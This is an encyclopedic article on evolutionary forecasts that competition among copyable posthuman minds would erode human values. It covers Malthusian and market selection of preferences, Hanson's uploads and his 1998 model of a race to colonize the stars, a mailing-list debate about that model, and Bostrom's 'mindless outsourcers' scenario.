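# Evolutionary forecasts that competition among posthumans would erode what people value

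## Before 1998: replicators, Malthus and minds that can be copied

Evolutionary forecasts about posthumans apply the theory of natural selection to the distant future. Posthumans are the successors of present-day people, whether altered biological descendants, human minds running as software, or artificial minds. The best-known forecasts come from the economist Robin Hanson, who in 1998 modelled an unregulated race to colonize the stars, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2004 that competition among minds could eliminate consciousness and play. Both asked whether what people value will survive if future minds compete and copy themselves.

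In a short online message, *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) wrote that if people with today's values dominated a rich and powerful civilization, people today would probably approve of most of what it did. He then asked whether evolutionary pressure would leave those values in place. His question combines three separate ones: whether selection would operate on future minds at all, what it would favour if it did, and whether the result would be bad. Someone can accept that selection will operate but disagree about which traits will win, or accept a forecast of the winning traits without thinking the result bad.

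### What selection needs in order to work

Much of the reasoning follows the gene's-eye view, which the biologist Richard Dawkins popularized in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). This view explains a trait by how well it spreads the replicators that produce it, whether or not it helps the organism that carries them. A replicator is anything that gets copied and whose features affect how many copies are made. Genes are the standard example, but computer programs and habits can be replicators too.

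Maternal care illustrates the explanation. *In Defence of Selfish Genes* (Dawkins, 1981) argues that genes that lead mothers to look after their young tend to survive in the bodies of the infants, while genes that lead mothers to neglect their young tend to end up in dead infants. Over many generations the genes for maternal care fill the population, and mothers care for their young even though nobody intended this result.

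Dawkins was replying to the philosopher Mary Midgley, who had objected that a gene can no more be selfish than an atom can be jealous. He answered that biologists define the word by effects, so behaviour is selfish if it raises an entity's own chances of survival at the expense of another's, and altruistic if it does the reverse. An oak tree has no feelings, but it would count as altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it and so spared the saplings nearby. By this definition, a "selfish" gene can produce a tender and self-sacrificing parent. Similarly, an evolutionary forecast can predict that whichever motives lead to the most copies will become common among future minds, without predicting that those motives will be selfish.

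A replicator can also spread while harming its carriers. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) described a case in house mice. A male with one copy of such a gene passes it to more than half of his surviving sperm, so the gene becomes more common. Mice with two copies die or are sterile, and a sterility gene can spread through a small population and drive it extinct.

Lewontin, an evolutionary biologist, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

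- Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation).
- The differences affect how well they survive and reproduce in a given environment (differences in fitness).
- Offspring resemble their parents in this respect (heredity).

While all three hold, the population will change. Fitness here means the rate at which a type leaves copies or descendants in a particular environment, and implies no judgement of worth. Lewontin's example was an experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA molecules copy themselves in a test tube. With an inhibitor in the mixture, the original strain doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. Starting from equal numbers, the mutant would outnumber the original by more than a thousand to one after forty minutes. Without the inhibitor, both strains doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

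The conditions do not require genes. Lewontin pointed out that a population would evolve just the same if parents passed on their traits through culture. If people who want large families raise children who also want them, that wish can spread without a gene for it. A program meets the heredity condition almost perfectly, because a copy has every feature of the original. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich note that Darwin extended selection to languages and that computer scientists later built it into "genetic algorithms". They caution that the conditions are minimal and that a process can meet them to varying degrees. Most computer viruses, for instance, spread at different rates but do not mutate, so selection has few new variants to act on. A separate dispute began after 2023 over whether AI systems meet the conditions in any strong sense.

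Scarcity is not on the list either. If two strains of bacteria divide at different speeds, the faster one will make up a growing share of the population even in a flask with more food than either can use. Selection alone therefore determines which types become common, but not whether they live in comfort or in want, and forecasters needed Malthus's argument to predict the latter.

### Malthus and the selection of preferences

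Thomas Malthus, the English economist whose *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) gave Darwin the idea of a struggle for existence, argued that when people have more than they need to live on, they raise more children and the population grows. Because land is limited, each extra worker adds less to output than the one before, so income per head falls until people can only just replace themselves and growth stops. A better plough or a new field then leads to a larger population that is no richer than before. In this Malthusian condition, population grows as fast as resources allow and average income stays near subsistence.

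Malthus took human wants more or less as given. But when resources are plentiful, some people have more children and others take more leisure, and if their children inherit these tendencies, selection acts on the wants too. Hansson and Stuart (1990) modeled this in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*. They assumed an economy on a steady growth path and a population whose size depends on people's choices. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximize fitness given the available resources, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain.

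The model also predicts that the survivors save at the golden rule rate, which makes consumption per head as high as it can permanently be. Let k be capital per head, f(k) the output it yields, and n the rate of population growth. Ignoring wear and tear, each generation must set aside nk to equip the newcomers, which leaves f(k) − nk to consume. Consumption is highest when the return on the last unit of capital equals n. People who save this way give the welfare of later generations the same weight as their own. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, explains that the discount rate should therefore track long-run population growth. Hansson and Stuart, using European figures since 1500, put that growth between zero and a few per cent a year.

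Collins notes that people in rich Western countries save well below the golden rule. *Evolutionary Biology in Economics*, a survey by Collins, Baer and Weber (2016), also points out that Hansson and Stuart assumed without argument that consumption raises fitness, and never set out how people divide their resources between consuming and reproducing. The survey cites evidence that people in modern societies have fewer children than would maximize their descendants. The usual reply is that the human environment has changed too fast for selection to catch up. That may well be right, but it means that present behaviour tells us little about the model either way, because the model describes where preferences would settle if conditions stayed the same for long enough.

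### Selection by wealth

One type can also displace another by means other than births. In their 1992 paper "Evolution and Market Behavior", Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied which investors come to hold the wealth in a market. Economists had long assumed that careless investors lose their money to rational ones, so that prices end up as if everyone were rational. Blume and Easley tested this assumption in a model where traders repeatedly bet on uncertain events by buying assets, each of which pays out in one possible outcome. Traders differ in the share of their wealth they save each round and in how they divide those savings among the assets.

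A simplified version shows what decides the contest. Say a trader saves a fraction s of her wealth and puts fractions a₁, a₂ and so on of her savings on outcomes whose true probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on. Her wealth then grows in the long run at the rate

log s + p₁ log a₁ + p₂ log a₂ + … − (a term for market prices).

All traders face the same prices, so the last term drops out when comparing any two of them. The rest is highest for a trader who saves as much as possible and whose bets match the true probabilities. According to Blume and Easley's theorem, as restated in their *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), a trader who alone has the highest expected growth rate of wealth share eventually owns everything, and prices look as if nobody else were in the market. Such a trader behaves like someone with correct beliefs, the patience to save at least as much as anyone else, and logarithmic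 utility, meaning that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to her satisfaction.

Rationality by itself does not guarantee survival. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. One trader splits her savings 60–40 between heads and tails, matching the true odds, and another splits his 80–20. If both save the same share of their wealth, she gains on him by about 11 per cent a round. But if she spends a fifth of her wealth each round and he spends a twentieth, her wealth shrinks relative to his by more than 6 per cent a round, even though she judges the coin correctly. She may be perfectly rational and simply like spending, but in this model that preference puts her at a competitive disadvantage.

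Later work narrowed the result. In 2000 the economist Alvaro Sandroni studied markets in which people can trade on every contingency, and showed that among equally patient traders only those with correct beliefs survive. Blume and Easley extended this in 2006 and found that attitudes to risk do not affect survival in such markets, so the logarithmic utility of the 1992 paper is not generally required. Where some contingencies cannot be traded, even correct beliefs may not be enough. Over-optimistic traders can push up the price of an asset until rational traders choose to save less, and the rational traders eventually disappear from the market. In these results, patience is a more dependable advantage than caution or good judgement.

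Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, describe their models as "distinctly not biological". Money moves between traders, but nothing corresponds to a gene or a birth. A trader who loses everything may go on living and wanting the same things. Market selection would change which minds exist, and not just which of them are rich, only if wealth were used to buy new minds.

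### Minds that can be copied

Speculation about evolving machines is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, the roboticist Moravec (1994) compared factory machinery without computers to single-celled organisms, and the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates. He expected reptile-like and later mammal-like machines as computers improved. His comparison is about what machines can do and implies nothing about competition among them.

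Uploading, which means running a human mind as software, brought competition into the discussion. *Pattern Identity* recounts a 1988 scenario of Moravec's in which a robot surgeon opens a patient's skull and scans the brain a few millimetres at a time with instruments in its hand. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compared uploading to moving a program to a new type of computer, which an engineer can do without understanding the program if she understands the language it is written in. Similarly, scientists with good models of single brain cells and a full map of their connections could run a particular person's brain on a computer without knowing how it thinks. Hanson assumed they would do this before anyone could write a human-level intelligence from scratch.

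Hanson thought the most dramatic consequence of uploads would be that they could be copied. A copied adult could start work at once, without the two decades it takes to raise and train a human child. Hanson accepted that Darwinian pressure would in the long run favour people who want large families, and mentioned the Hutterites, a religious group in North America that averaged nine children per family for a century. But this process is slow among biological humans, and economic growth can outpace it. Uploads could multiply as fast as factories built computers and bodies for them. Using designs for molecular-scale computers by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, Hanson calculated that an upload could have a body 7 millimetres tall and think about 260 times faster than a human, and that billions of such people could live in one high-rise building.

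His argument about wages uses the example of a contract lawyer, an upload with no particular wish for more of herself. Someone offers to pay for a copy. She might reasonably agree if the copy would earn enough to find life worth living, even after repaying the loan for its computer and body. As long as wages stay above that level, the same reasoning supports further copies. Each one adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers their wages. The copying stops when the wage nears the lowest that any capable upload will accept, and by then a large fraction of all contract lawyers may be copies of one person. Even if most uploads refused to take part, a few willing ones would be enough to produce this result, so long as there were too many of them to agree to keep wages up.

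This floor can still be above the cost of running a copy. If running one costs 10 a year and the most willing lawyer insists on 15, wages fall to 15. They fall further only if uploads become willing to work for less, which Hanson expected to happen. Copies inherit their values almost exactly, lenders would look for people prepared to work for little, and lineages content with 12 would underbid those that want 15. Uploads who "value life even when life is hard" would soon make up most of the population.

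Even so, Hanson did not predict the greatest possible poverty. Lineages that copied themselves wildly would grow for a while and then fall behind, because long-run success depends on the return a lineage earns on all its spending, including on skills and leisure. Rest that makes workers more productive would therefore survive, while "frills", meaning consumption that does not raise later output enough to cover its cost, would disappear. He also expected attitudes to death to change, because an upload who sees the end of a short-lived copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening can take profitable risks that others refuse. Children would be a poor investment compared with copies of trained adults, although he thought the desire for children might be the hardest attitude to change.

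Hanson did not present this as a catastrophe. He expected total wealth to rise even as wages fell, so ordinary humans who owned shares or land could stop working and still grow richer. In his view, the copies' choice to multiply would show that they preferred many poorer selves to one rich one, much as parents accept the cost of children. This argument is weaker than the economic one. If selection has filled the world with minds that approve of their lives, their approval is a result of that selection and doesn't establish whether people today should welcome the outcome.

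The forecast also depends on copying remaining unrestricted. Hanson granted that governments might forbid it, and that a family of copies might agree to limit its own numbers to keep its price up. But he argued that without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would allow uploading sooner or later, so a ban elsewhere would only delay the change.

By 1997 Hanson had considered the two economics papers together. In sexual reproduction a child carries half of each parent's genes, and Collins and colleagues report a 1994 calculation by the anthropologist Alan Rogers that selection would therefore lead people to discount the future by about half per generation. A copy carries everything, so a lineage of copies has no such reason to be impatient. Hanson concluded that the future belonged to "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians" (Bayesians revise their beliefs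 strictly by the rules of probability). Later research on markets supports the prediction of patience better than the prediction of risk aversion. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) cited both papers as precedents for a selection effect, a pattern that appears because only certain types remain to be observed, and used it to predict who would lead the colonization of space.

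## 1998: Hanson's model of a race to colonize the stars

Hanson wrote *Burning the Cosmic Commons* to contribute to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The universe is more than ten billion years old, and a civilization that began to spread from star to star a billion years ago could have reached Earth by now. Yet no aliens live here, no strong, steady radio signals come from nearby stars, and astrophysicists explain what they observe without invoking alien engineering. Writers on the subject call this the Great Silence. Some concluded that technological civilizations are extremely rare. Several prominent astronomers thought instead that civilizations could be common but seldom expand, and supported this view with an argument from natural selection.

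### The astronomers' argument for peaceful civilizations

In a passage that Hanson quotes, Michael Papagiannis argued in 1984 that the distances between stars confine every civilization to a finite stock of resources. Civilizations that kept growing would run into a crisis, and only those that replaced material growth with other goals would survive it. The Galaxy would therefore fill with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". In *The Evolution of Technological Civilizations* (1988), Papagiannis added that nobody could realistically ship resources between stars, so a civilization could last the one to ten million years that astronomers often assumed only if its use of matter and energy practically stopped growing.

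Carl Sagan and William Newman reached a similar conclusion in 1983 by considering weapons. In their view, aggressive civilizations destroy themselves soon after they gain the means to, so the societies that survive long enough to colonize much of the Galaxy are the ones least inclined to conquer it. They thought every state and individual in such a society would have to be peaceful.

Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*, had already argued that expansion would be slow. They noted that even if colonists spread at the speed of light, new planets could absorb a population growing at 2 per cent a year for only about 500 years, so every long-lived society must bring its growth close to zero. They also imagined a society that had abolished ageing, where accidents would be a leading cause of death and spaceflight would be more dangerous than staying at home. If people inherited their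 attitude to risk, the adventurous would gradually die out and leave a population committed to stasis. Newman and Sagan added that this requires people who care about long life to reproduce at the same rate as people who do not. That condition excludes the kind of lineage Hanson later studied, whose members often die in flight but multiply at every new star.

Their model came from population biology. In it, colonists diffuse from crowded worlds to empty ones, and only worlds near the frontier send any out. With some population growth, colonists from the nearest civilization could have reached Earth only if it had lasted more than 30 million years. With zero growth, it would need to have lasted 13 billion years, close to the age of the universe.

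The argument from weapons has some force while each civilization occupies one planet and one war can end it. It has much less once colonies lie light-years apart, because a war at one star leaves the others standing. The argument also has to hold for nearly everyone, because a single faction willing and able to expand could colonize the Galaxy even if all the others held back. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) made this objection to many arguments from sustainability, and called the assumption that all members of all civilizations behave alike the "monocultural fallacy". Its upper estimate for how long colonizing the Galaxy would take was under a billion years.

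Hanson complained that astronomers had been relying on intuitive theories of society, and that diffusion models like Newman and Sagan's build particular behaviour into their equations. In such a model, the assumed rate of emigration determines how fast the frontier moves. He proposed to let colonists choose among many strategies and work out which would remain at the frontier after a very long time. He described his assumptions as reasonable and often used, and granted that others were possible.

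### What the model assumes

The paper uses a small vocabulary of its own. A seed is a colonizing probe, and an oasis is a place with usable resources, usually a star system. A seed lands at an oasis, grows into a colony, and the colony launches more seeds. The leading edge is the farthest front of this process. Hanson made these main assumptions:

- Colonists differ in their values, or their values mutate often enough to produce differences.
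- Each colony is free to act on its own values.
- Nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis before settling there, so the first seed to land keeps it.
- Technology has stopped improving.
- Colonization has continued for long enough, and far enough from any rival wave, for selection to determine who is at the front.

Hanson's model meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Colonists vary in their values, their descendants inherit those values, and fitness differs because some strategies keep up with the frontier while others do not.

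Hanson defended the assumption about property by arguing that if seeds at the front travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, it is hard to see how anyone could get ahead of them to guard an empty star. He thought it plausible that technology would be fixed in the distant future, when engineers have learned the laws of physics and explored a very wide range of designs.

Other assumptions simplify the mathematics. Oases are identical and evenly spread, and seeds fly much farther than the distance between neighbouring oases. A seed commits to one target and is too weak to try another if it fails. Selection requires colonies to differ at first, but the model describes only the population that remains afterwards, in which all colonies have the same preferences and technology.

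### Deriving the leading edge

A generation starts when a seed lands. The colony grows for s years, after which it has R(s) resources to spend on seeds, net of the cost of building a launcher. Each seed costs C, so the colony can launch R/C of them. Dust grains, cosmic rays and internal failures destroy many seeds in flight. Hanson wrote A for the mortality factor, the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive a journey of x light-years. Dividing the number launched by this factor gives the expected number of survivors, which he called growth:

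G = R / (C × A)

If seeds fly at speed v, a full generation lasts T = s + x/v years, the stay plus the flight. In that time the lineage advances x light-years, so its average speed is x/T. At the very front all the oases are still empty and every surviving seed can land. The strategy found there must solve this problem:

maximize x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

A lineage with G below 1 shrinks every generation and disappears. A lineage with G above 1 grows in number while keeping up with the front. Some of its descendants could pull ahead by leaving slightly earlier or flying slightly farther, though they would multiply a little less. If any did so without dying out, their descendants would eventually fill the oases beyond the old front and become the new one. This process stops only when no lineage can go faster and still replace itself. Most colonists may want something other than speed, but they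 will not be the ones at the front.

An example with invented numbers, which do not come from Hanson's paper, shows how the trade-off works. Suppose a colony's resources grow as the cube of time, R = (s/10)³, with s in years. A seed costs 1 unit. Mortality is constant, meaning that a surviving seed faces the same risk in every light-year, with A = e^(0.1x). Seeds fly at half the speed of light. Setting G = 1 gives

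(s/10)³ = e^(0.1x), so x = 30 × ln(s/10).

If a colony stays s years before launching seeds that fly x light-years, a generation lasts s + 2x years and the average speed is x/(s + 2x). This speed is highest when x/s is highest, which happens when ln(s/10) = 1. The colony then stays about 27 years and launches about 20 seeds on flights of 30 light-years, and one seed survives on average. A generation takes about 87 years, and the front advances at 0.344 times the speed of light. Under all three strategies in the table, each colony produces an average of exactly one surviving seed.

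| Stay at the oasis (years) | Flight (light-years) | Seeds launched | Average speed (fraction of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.8 | 8 | 0.338 |
| 27.2 | 30 | 20 | 0.344 |
| 40 | 41.6 | 64 | 0.338 |

The differences in speed are under 2 per cent, but they accumulate. After 10,000 years the lineage with the 27-year stay is about 65 light-years ahead of the others, a little more than two flights. All the oases in between were empty when it arrived.

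A lineage with slack might stay 30 years, fly 30 light-years and launch 27 seeds, of which about 1.34 survive. Its numbers increase nineteenfold in ten generations, but it advances at only 0.333 of light speed. Any branch that leaves 2.8 years earlier gives up all of that growth, but it moves faster and takes the front.

### What the frontier rewards

At the leading edge, one seed per colony survives on average, however many the colony launches. Hanson described this edge as combining great growth at oases with equally great death between them. If an oasis is richer, colonists use the extra resources to fly farther or leave earlier until again only one seed survives, so the population at the front is no larger.

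Under these conditions, a tougher seed is worth a great deal. Suppose mortality is constant and a colony must launch a trillion seeds for one to arrive. If engineers halve the risk in each light-year, the chance of surviving the flight rises from one in a trillion to one in a million, because halving the mortality rate reduces A to its square root. A colony would therefore accept a million of these tougher seeds in place of a trillion of the originals, and if the risk were halved again, it would accept a thousand. In the example above, the square root of 20 is about 4.5, so a colony would spend up to 4.5 times the resources on a seed that faces half the risk, even with no change in its stay or its flight.

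With constant mortality, leading-edge colonists do not launch seeds until their colony's growth rate has begun to fall. When each seed takes 1 unit of resources, as in the example, the distance a lineage can fly is proportional to the logarithm of R, so the best time to leave is when the average growth rate over the whole stay is highest. While growth is still speeding up, each extra year raises that average, so the colony should stay. It should leave once its current growth rate has dropped to the average, which in the example happens after 27 years, when both are 11 per cent a year.

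From this, Hanson forecast that humanity's first colonists would not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth there had begun to slow, if they already had the preferences that selection will eventually favour. Economic growth rates have tended to rise over history, so by this reasoning a large exodus would come only after that trend reversed. The forecast is weaker than the result behind it because selection has not yet acted on the first colonists, who may leave early because they want to. In his conclusion, Hanson says the earliest stage, including its changing technology and attitudes to risk, needs more work.

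### The gene's-eye view of risk

If a colony at the front sends out 20 seeds, each with about a one in 20 chance of surviving, there is a 36 per cent probability that none of them arrives. A colonist who cared about her own descendants might well choose a shorter and safer flight, but the model treats colonists as risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the expected number of successes.

Hanson justified this by considering the risk to a "gene" that codes for colonist behaviour, rather than to a single seed. He supposed that many widely separated seeds carry copies of any one such gene, and that their misfortunes are mostly independent. If a million colonies carry the gene, each with the odds just described, the expected number of surviving seeds is a million, and chance will typically move the total by only about a thousand, or 0.1 per cent. Even colonists whose gene made them very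 cautious about its total number of copies would then have almost no reason to protect any one seed. Hanson cited Blume and Easley's 1992 paper in support.

This helps to reconcile the paper with Hanson's prediction a year earlier that the future would belong to risk-averse agents. An agent can be cautious about the fate of its whole lineage and still be nearly indifferent to the loss of any one member. As with Lewontin's mouse gene, the disposition can spread even though it harms its carriers. In the example, 19 of every 20 seeds are lost between the stars.

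The argument fails for dangers that strike many seeds at once. Hanson mentioned gamma-ray bursts and collisions with an opposing colonization wave but modeled neither. If such disasters are common, selection at the frontier might favor lineages that take precautions, because they could outlast faster ones.

Hanson made no claim in the paper about consciousness or leisure. His variables measure resources, costs, deaths, times and distances, and the equations would be the same whether a seed carried a crew of happy people or an unfeeling machine. He concluded that leading-edge colonists would mainly value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge. Their room for other pursuits would depend on how much those pursuits slowed them down, which he did not estimate. Nor did he argue that the outcome would be bad, although the word "burning" in the paper's title suggests waste.

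### Behind the front

Small variations in the timing and speed of seeds cause some lineages to fall behind. Most of the colonized universe should eventually lie far behind the leading edge, so the behaviour of these stragglers matters more to what an observer would see. They face a new problem, which Hanson called congestion: a seed may arrive at an oasis and find it occupied. He wrote Q for the probability that the target is free and U for the value a colonist places on a successful landing at a given place and time. Colonists choose their strategy to maximize

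G × Q × U′

where U′ is the value of a landing at the place and time their seeds will reach. Each generation thus cares about landings because they lead to further landings.

A colony in this position stays until its growth rate has fallen to the rate at which delay reduces the value of its seeds. That rate is highest at the leading edge and falls with each later generation, so later generations stay longer at their oases before they launch. In the long run, the process settles into a wave that keeps its shape as it moves. Within the wave, each generation on average falls further behind the front while growing in number. If all seeds are equally hard, later generations also send out more seeds at lower speeds.

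Once the wave is steady, the value of a landing depends only on how far behind the front it is, whenever it happens. This makes the colonists patient in an unusual sense. They value an investment in full even if it takes a million years to produce results, as long as the results keep up with the wave, but they value one less if it produces results next century and leaves the colony further back. Hanson's earlier economic sources predicted a less specific kind of patience. A frontier colonist would wait any length of time for a better seed design, but would have no interest in a beautiful city that took a thousand years to build and could not move.

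As empty oases become scarce, seeds land at poorer types of oasis and colonies use more resources to find out which targets are free. Some oases always stay empty, because a colony can launch only so many seeds and its lineage survives only if at least one of them lands. A seed's chance of finding a free oasis therefore cannot fall below a certain level. If no oasis can ever support more than 1,000 seeds, that level is one in 1,000.

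Seeds that picked their targets blindly could still take 99.9 per cent of oases before reaching this limit, and seeds that could tell free oases from occupied ones could take even more. An untouched solar system is possible in the model, but it would be a rare exception.

Hanson also found that the equations for this region fail if mortality is exactly constant. Every seed would then always do better by flying on to avoid crowding, so none would land. The numerical example above therefore describes only the leading edge. Behind it, the model requires the risk per light-year to rise as a seed ages.

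Hanson assumed that stragglers keep chasing the front because they have inherited the wish to be there. In his conclusion, he listed "selection-induced drift in colonist preferences" as something a better model should include. This is a large omission, because a lineage a thousand light-years behind the front gains little from a talent for racing. Selection there might reward colonists who defend what they hold or live on what the racers left.

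### What astronomers should see

Hanson used the model to offer an unusual explanation of the Great Silence, that a colonization wave may have passed through this region long ago and moved on. The few colonists who stayed behind would be too hurried to signal Earth or build anything large around a star.

Hanson thought the most puzzling observation was how much matter and energy seems to go unused. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1 per cent of each star's light. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler had expected a colonization wave to exhaust everything in its path. In Hanson's model, colonists take only what supports fast growth, and collecting most of a star's light or extracting its mass may take too long. He compared the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks almost untouched.

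Hanson (1999) gave an example in an online message titled *Burning Cosmic Commons*. If seeds grew faster in comets than in asteroids, a region that a colonization wave had crossed might have many asteroids and few comets left. Something even better for seeds than comets might also have once existed, but people have never seen it because the wave consumed it.

The paper makes several predictions that astronomers could test:

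- A "wall" of fresh colonization should be visible at some distance, though perhaps a very great one.
- Resources that support rapid growth should be missing from this region, with a sharp cutoff at the growth rate colonists were willing to accept.
- Rubbish, old mines or launchers may remain where those resources used to be.
- Wrecked seeds and their exhaust may drift between the stars.

Colonists in the model have no reason to hide any of this. But Hanson conceded that existing observations are not puzzling if expanding civilizations almost never arise. The silence alone is therefore no reason to prefer his model to the simpler view that no colonists have ever reached our part of space. Only the model's more specific predictions could distinguish the two, and he wrote that astronomers had not yet confirmed or refuted them.

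Hanson considered the neglect of slower waves perhaps the paper's most serious omission. After the fastest colonists have moved on, others with different preferences might follow and use the oases that grow too slowly to interest the leaders. If a second wave starts from the same place and travels at less than 79 per cent of the leaders' speed, it fills less than half the volume they have reached (0.79 cubed is about 0.49), so predictions that ignore it may still be reasonable. A faster second wave, or one from another origin, would need a more complex analysis. The paper also leaves out property rights and other forms of coordination among colonies, and treats the space between oases as uniform.

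### The exchange with Wei Dai and Eugene Leitl

Hanson announced a first draft on an online mailing list on 17 March 1998, and readers soon questioned two of these omissions. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, doubted that property rights were impossible to enforce. He suggested that other colonists in the same area could do the policing, treat all of a violator's descendants as outcasts and attack them on sight.

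Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, replied that effective property rights would slow the colonization wave, since without them it already moves as fast as it can. Anyone who ignored the rules could then get ahead. He called such colonists "sooners", after the settlers who entered Oklahoma before the official start of its 1889 land rush. He wrote that the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead, and that they would not necessarily care about being outcasts if they stayed ahead of everyone who might punish them.

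The invented numbers from the earlier example show why catching up gets so much harder as the gap widens. Suppose the sooners travel at the maximum sustainable speed of 0.344 of light speed. Pursuers can go faster only by accepting G below 1. If they let their numbers halve every generation, they reach 0.368 of light speed and gain about 1.9 light-years per generation. Closing a gap of 20 light-years takes them about ten generations, so more than a thousand colonies must start for one to catch up. A gap of 40 light-years requires more than a million.

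This is a strong reply to the idea of chasing violators, but it is less effective against Dai's other suggestion. He argued that if colonists of common ancestry held large regions of the front, they might respect one another's claims, and violations would occur only at the borders. Hanson answered that the colonists in each region would still fear falling behind their neighbours, so the pressure for speed would remain. Dai (1998) then asked whether that pressure would apply only at the borders. If so, colonists would concentrate their resources there and might leave the interiors of their regions relatively untouched, which could also explain the silence around Earth. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for very long, but said someone would have to work out a model to find out.

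Dai also pointed out that perfect property rights would make the problem simple, because colonists could divide up the stars before they left home and then each expand at their own pace. Hanson had not modelled this case. He liked the case without property rights because selection alone determines behaviour in it. If property rights can change what colonists do, their behaviour depends on what they happen to value, and he was not sure how to predict that. This is a good reason to study the case without property rights first, but it does not make that case more likely.

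Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, posting as "Red Hat Linux User" (1998), asked where the artefacts were and why astronomers saw no infrared traces of them. Hanson replied that the colonists in his model might not stay long enough to build anything visible. Leitl accepted this for the pioneers but not for those who came after them. He argued that self-copying machines mutate, so some of the pioneers' descendants would settle down as squatters, and that other squatters would follow close behind in any case. Hanson called the objection plausible but said that he had not modelled it and that it was unclear how much such machines would mutate.

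The squatters reveal a tension in the paper's assumptions. Selection at the front requires values that vary or mutate, but the region behind it stays quiet only if descendants keep their ancestors' wish to move on. A very low mutation rate might satisfy both conditions, with enough variation for the fastest strategy to emerge over a long period but too little to produce many squatters. Even a few squatters, though, could multiply on resources the racers had ignored and later fill the region.

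Hal Finney, a computer scientist on the list, made a similar point the next year. He expected a second wave of replicators to evolve to specialize in the first wave's leftovers, since the stars and large planets would still be there. Hanson agreed and added that third and fourth waves might follow. He now wrote that stationary life would eventually fill the whole region, but this might take longer than a naive analysis suggests, because earlier waves would already have removed whatever made fast growth easy.

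## 2001 to 2004: Bostrom's argument that consciousness and leisure could be selected away

Hanson's model of colonization did not cover consciousness, but Bostrom asked what competition would do to the minds themselves. He argued that future minds could grow more complex and intelligent than human ones while everything people value disappeared. He circulated a draft in May 2001, outlined the argument in an appendix to *Existential Risks* (2002), and published it in full as *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), thanking Hanson and Wei Dai for their comments.

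### The Panglossian view

Bostrom named the belief he was attacking after Dr Pangloss, the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who thinks he lives in the best of all possible worlds. On the Panglossian view, the past success of biological, cultural and technological evolution gives people good grounds to expect more of the same. Simple, mindless replicators gave rise to conscious animals and then to people with language and reason. In the past few centuries, people have gained longer lives, far more knowledge and much higher productivity. Bostrom was willing to call this progress, but he raised two objections to assuming it would continue.

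Bostrom argued that life's past progress on Earth may have been luck. Suppose that on 99.9 per cent of the planets where life begins, it dies out before any intelligent observer appears. Observers on the remaining 0.1 per cent would still look back on an unbroken history of survival and growing complexity, much as they would if life almost always succeeded. People on Earth therefore cannot tell from their own success alone whether the odds were good or bad. Bostrom called this an observation selection effect, because evidence can come only from places where somebody exists to collect it. He allowed that the details of evolutionary history might reveal more about the odds, but he did not examine them.

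The paper rests on the other objection, that even if the rise of intelligent life was nearly inevitable, a trend that has held for billions of years can stop or continue in a form that nobody would welcome. To focus on the second possibility, Bostrom set aside sudden disasters, such as pandemics and nuclear war, and evolution back to simpler forms of life. He assumed that complexity keeps increasing and asked whether value would increase with it. In 2002 he had called the bad outcome an "evolutionary whimper", after T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

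Bostrom claimed only that such an outcome is possible. He wrote that people have no strong reason to expect or rule out conditions that would favour it, and he recommended agnosticism. *Existential Risks* gives his opinion that the probability of an existential disaster, one that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, should not be put below 25 per cent. Neither work gives a separate figure for evolutionary disasters.

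This modest aim makes the argument easier to defend. To undermine confidence that the future will be good, Bostrom needs to describe a bad course of events that nobody has good grounds to dismiss, but he doesn't have to show that it is the most likely one. Readers therefore learn little about how worried they should be. His conclusions about what to do, which involve placing evolution under the control of a single world authority, also apply only if the bad course is the default.

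### The mindless outsourcers

Bostrom's first scenario begins with uploads, some of whom make many copies of themselves. Neuroscientists and AI researchers then learn to isolate single mental abilities as modules and connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which puts pressure on everyone to standardize. Where several standards survive, some modules specialize in translating between them.

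An upload in this economy has to decide which kinds of thinking to do herself. She has little reason to know arithmetic if she can rent a better arithmetic module whenever she does her accounts. She can also hire a language module to put her thoughts into words and, eventually, an executive module that scans her goals and runs her life in whatever way best achieves them. Some uploads will prefer to keep most of these abilities, and Bostrom compared them to people who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans. They get less done than uploads who outsource, so over time their competitors displace them.

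The scenario fails if minds work best as single units of roughly human size. A language module might need to fit a particular arithmetic module, and both might need to fit the executive, in which case parts from different minds would not work well together. Bostrom raised this possibility and pointed to research on the economics of firms, beginning with a 1937 paper by Ronald Coase. Coase asked why companies employ staff when they could buy each task separately on the market, and answered that arranging every purchase has its own costs. Similarly, an upload would put her own thoughts into words if briefing an outside language module took more effort.

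Bostrom replied that human minds may be the best design only for human brains. Software can copy its parts and exchange large amounts of data with other software, which brains cannot do, and engineers can give it structures that living neurons could not form. Without the brain's limits, the most efficient designs might be single modules, vast colonies of them, or minds as complex as a human's but with a completely different structure. Bostrom did not work out which of these would win, or estimate the coordination costs central to Coase's argument.

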